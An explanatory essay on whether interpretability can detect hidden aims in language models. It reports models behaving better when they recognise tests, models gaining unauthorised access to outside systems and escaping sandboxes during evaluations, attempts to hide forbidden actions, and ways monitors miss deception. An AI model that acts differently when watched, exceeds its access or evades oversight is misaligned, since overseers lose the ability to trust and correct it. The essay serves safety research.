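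The audit is also a useful test of auditors. Because the researchers planted the objective, they could see which searches missed it. When a search of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the search failed or there was nothing to find.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $p$ be the chance, before the search, that a model has a hidden aim, and let $d$ be the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden aim is

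$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the chance $p$ that a model has a hidden aim is 10%. If a search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1% when the search can detect 90% of hidden aims, to about 5% when it can detect half, and only to about 9% when it can detect a tenth.

Three of the four teams in the audit succeeded, but this doesn't establish that $d$ is 75%, because the teams all studied one model and had different access to it. An aim that arises by accident in training may also be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

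A search that relies on a circuit map can have a high $d$ only if the map includes the mechanism, researchers recognise it there, and it is active on the prompts they examine. There are reasons to doubt all three conditions.

Existing maps leave out a lot, including what falls into the error terms of attribution graphs. Nanda and his co-authors see no sign that this approximation error is going away. A hidden mechanism could also be small. Han and colleagues found that a reasoning task could depend heavily on 0.1% of a model's neurons, so a map that covers 99% of the neurons could still miss something important.

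If a map omits a mechanism with a large effect on the model's behaviour, researchers should be able to detect the omission by running only the mapped components and comparing the output with the full model's. But the outputs would differ only on prompts where the missing mechanism was active.

The mechanism behind deceptive behaviour is hard to recognise because it may not contain a part that anyone would label "deception". Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, quoted by thezvi, considers "deception" a useful starting point but expects the components behind such behaviour to have a finer structure, which researchers will discover only by looking. Each of those components could have an innocent label.

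A feature for lying might be active even when the model isn't lying, because the model is reading a novel about a liar or checking whether someone is deceiving the user. Nanda and colleagues also warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", then fail on real strategic deception.

The requirement that the mechanism be active on the tested prompts may be the hardest to meet, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested and chose the most ethical action to pass.

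Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic countered this with a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that researchers add or subtract while the model runs. They made the best one from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In general form, the method is

$$v = x^{\text{test}} - x^{\text{real}}, \qquad x_i' = x_i - \alpha v$$

where $x^{\text{test}}$ and $x^{\text{real}}$ are activations on a prompt that resembles a test and one that doesn't, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the vector subtracted, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%.

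The true rate could be higher than that figure, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. It could also be lower, because subtracting a vector might itself cause bad behaviour, and Nanda and colleagues regard ruling this out as a core difficulty. In any case, a map based only on the original transcripts would have described a model that was behaving well.

Newer models still suspect that they are being tested. The Transformer news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, even though the model hadn't written it down. Its successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, expressed such suspicion openly more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives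 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

Even a search for events that have already happened can miss some. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, but its AI-assisted search had missed a set of relevant ones, and a scan of those revealed a fourth incident. Unlike someone searching a model's weights for an unknown mechanism, the investigators knew what they were looking for and could read the transcripts as text.

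### How much researchers hope for

The argument for mapping a whole model is that it would remove many of these doubts. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the hope that a full circuit diagram would let researchers predict what a model will do in new situations, safely change its goals and audit its alignment with high confidence.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expressed a version of this hope in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he worried that AI would become very powerful before the tools were ready. Detecting most problems would still not be enough to show that a model has none, because the tools could miss the one that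 matters.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 post that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests will be reliable enough on their own either. He recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

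Layering several detection methods can reduce the chance of missing a hidden aim. In a hypothetical case where three methods miss the aim 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only 3% of the time. But the failures may well be related. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a behavioural test will miss the aim, and a tool that reads the model's activations during that test may miss it too. The layers help most when they fail for different reasons, as steering and ordinary testing did with Sonnet 4.5.

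Goodfire's late-2026 position is much more hopeful. Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that each explanation makes the neighbouring ones easier, as in a crossword. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. On this view, it makes sense to explain the whole network first and look for deception afterwards. He calls the strongest version of the claim, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

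If Cammarata is right, the map would include more of any hidden mechanism, and researchers would have a better chance of recognising it. But his argument helps less with untested inputs, because researchers would still need to know what the labelled neurons do together when the model isn't being tested. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thinks the work is an important advance but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved, let alone alignment.

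### Two laboratories change their priorities

Laboratories have mostly moved away from trying to map models completely. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that over the previous year it had turned from complete reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts with a problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, then finds a task on current models to measure progress. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering or reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only if those fail.

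The team gave several reasons. It was disappointed with its own and other people's progress on full reverse engineering. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents that use tools. And the work on Sonnet 4.5 had helped without anyone understanding the model in depth.

The researchers also studied sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. They made the features reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, but they couldn't tell how useful that improvement was. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. For instance, the team predicted that a classifier built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, which turned out to be mostly false. The features also didn't beat the simple steering vector on Sonnet 4.5, but they remained useful for discovering things that nobody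 had thought to look for.

Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several. They don't argue that it should stop, but they want people to judge it by its results on real tasks.

Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The same commenter worried that much of the field no longer even tries to solve misalignment. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

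Part of this disagreement is about which kind of claim interpretability needs to support. Steering and similar tools are good for finding problems. But a hundred successful searches for particular problems wouldn't be evidence that a model has none, so anyone who needs to make a strong claim of absence still needs something closer to the old ambition. The pragmatists reply that they don't expect to be able to support such a claim in time. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five.

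Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It has since shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes a model's processing at other levels of detail.

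One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the computation is missing from the text, people who monitor only the text will miss more, so Anthropic's team wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

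The other main reason is a growing need to investigate incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did. Because they are asking about a particular event, a partial understanding of the model may be enough to answer them.

### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Some of this work already informs the assessments that developers make before releasing a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

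1. The first takes an activation vector and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
2. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.

Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description must contain information about the vector. In the Opus 4.6 audit, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this down. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods. In one benchmark, AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those using the comparison methods, and could succeed without the model's training data.

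The descriptions need independent checks because the training doesn't directly reward true or readable ones. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, objects that users can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool may invent the thoughts it is meant to detect. The second objection is a serious problem for existence claims, which otherwise need only one good example. A description that mentions deception therefore needs to be followed up with other experiments before it counts as a finding.

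Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic introduced another coarse method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. Like the logit lens, it translates a model's intermediate activations into words. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, it might show "Texas" at a middle layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the lens averages such matrices over many token positions:

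$$\bar{J}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_{\ell,n}$$

Here $J_{\ell,n}$ is the matrix for layer $\ell$ at position $n$. The average gives one fixed translation for each layer. Because every position has equal weight, a few very noisy ones can spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improve on this by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate matrix to each group and combining the matrices with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that translate badly. The improved version more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

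Gurnee and his co-authors concluded that models have a small set of concepts available to put into words, and that they use these concepts for multi-step reasoning. Other processing seems more automatic and happens outside this set. If so, the lens could reveal a plan that a model has worked out but not written down, without anyone mapping the heads involved. But it can't support a claim that a model has no harmful mechanism, because the mechanism might be part of the automatic processing.

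Interpretability is one of many sources of evidence Anthropic uses to judge a model's overall risk. In one risk report, Anthropic had to support the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The evidence included the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to carry out sabotage, exercises with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and "exploratory" interpretability investigations.

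Recent changes in the overall judgement of risk have come from the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, raised the risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed this to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. In November 2026, it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by the 5.2 models in high-stakes situations as low. According to Help Net Security, that assessment drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

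Some of the behavioural evidence was encouraging. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement is large, but a model that recognises tests more often might also be more careful in them. Internal methods such as steering could help to distinguish these explanations, for instance by showing whether the rate rises when researchers suppress the model's recognition of tests. That experiment wouldn't need a map of the circuit that produces the behaviour, and neither did the work on Sonnet 4.5 or the text descriptions in the Opus 4.6 audit.

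### Training models whose circuits are easier to read

OpenAI has tried changing the models instead of the methods for studying them. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2 in which training forces the vast majority of the weights to be zero. This leaves each neuron with a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model. The researchers then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its ability to do a simple task, and examined what was left.

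One task was to close a string of text in the programming language Python, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must end with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit works as follows:

1. The token for the opening mark writes to one number in the residual stream if the mark is single and another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block turn these into a signal that there is a quotation mark and a signal for which kind it is.
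3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit uses only five dimensions of the residual stream, the two neurons, and one query-key channel and one value channel in the attention layer. It still does the task when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. It is easier to follow than most circuits in ordinary models because researchers can see both how the head finds the right token and what it copies from there.

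More complicated behaviour was harder to explain. To work out the type of a variable in a Python program, the model uses one attention operation to copy the variable's name to where the program defines it, and a later one to copy the type from there to where the variable appears again. OpenAI could explain this circuit only partly, but well enough to predict some of the model's behaviour.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger sparse models had simpler circuits and were more capable, which gives some hope that the approach could scale. But the sparse models are still much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

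Sparse models are also inefficient to train and cost more to run than ordinary models. OpenAI suggests either finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models or extracting sparse circuits from ordinary ones. In late 2025, Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

The compute that sparse models require matters for alignment because a sparse model's circuits are direct evidence only about that model. OpenAI hopes that recurring patterns in these circuits will suggest where to look in the most capable models. But if a developer studies a sparse model and then releases an ordinary one, the released model could have developed a hidden aim that the sparse model lacks.
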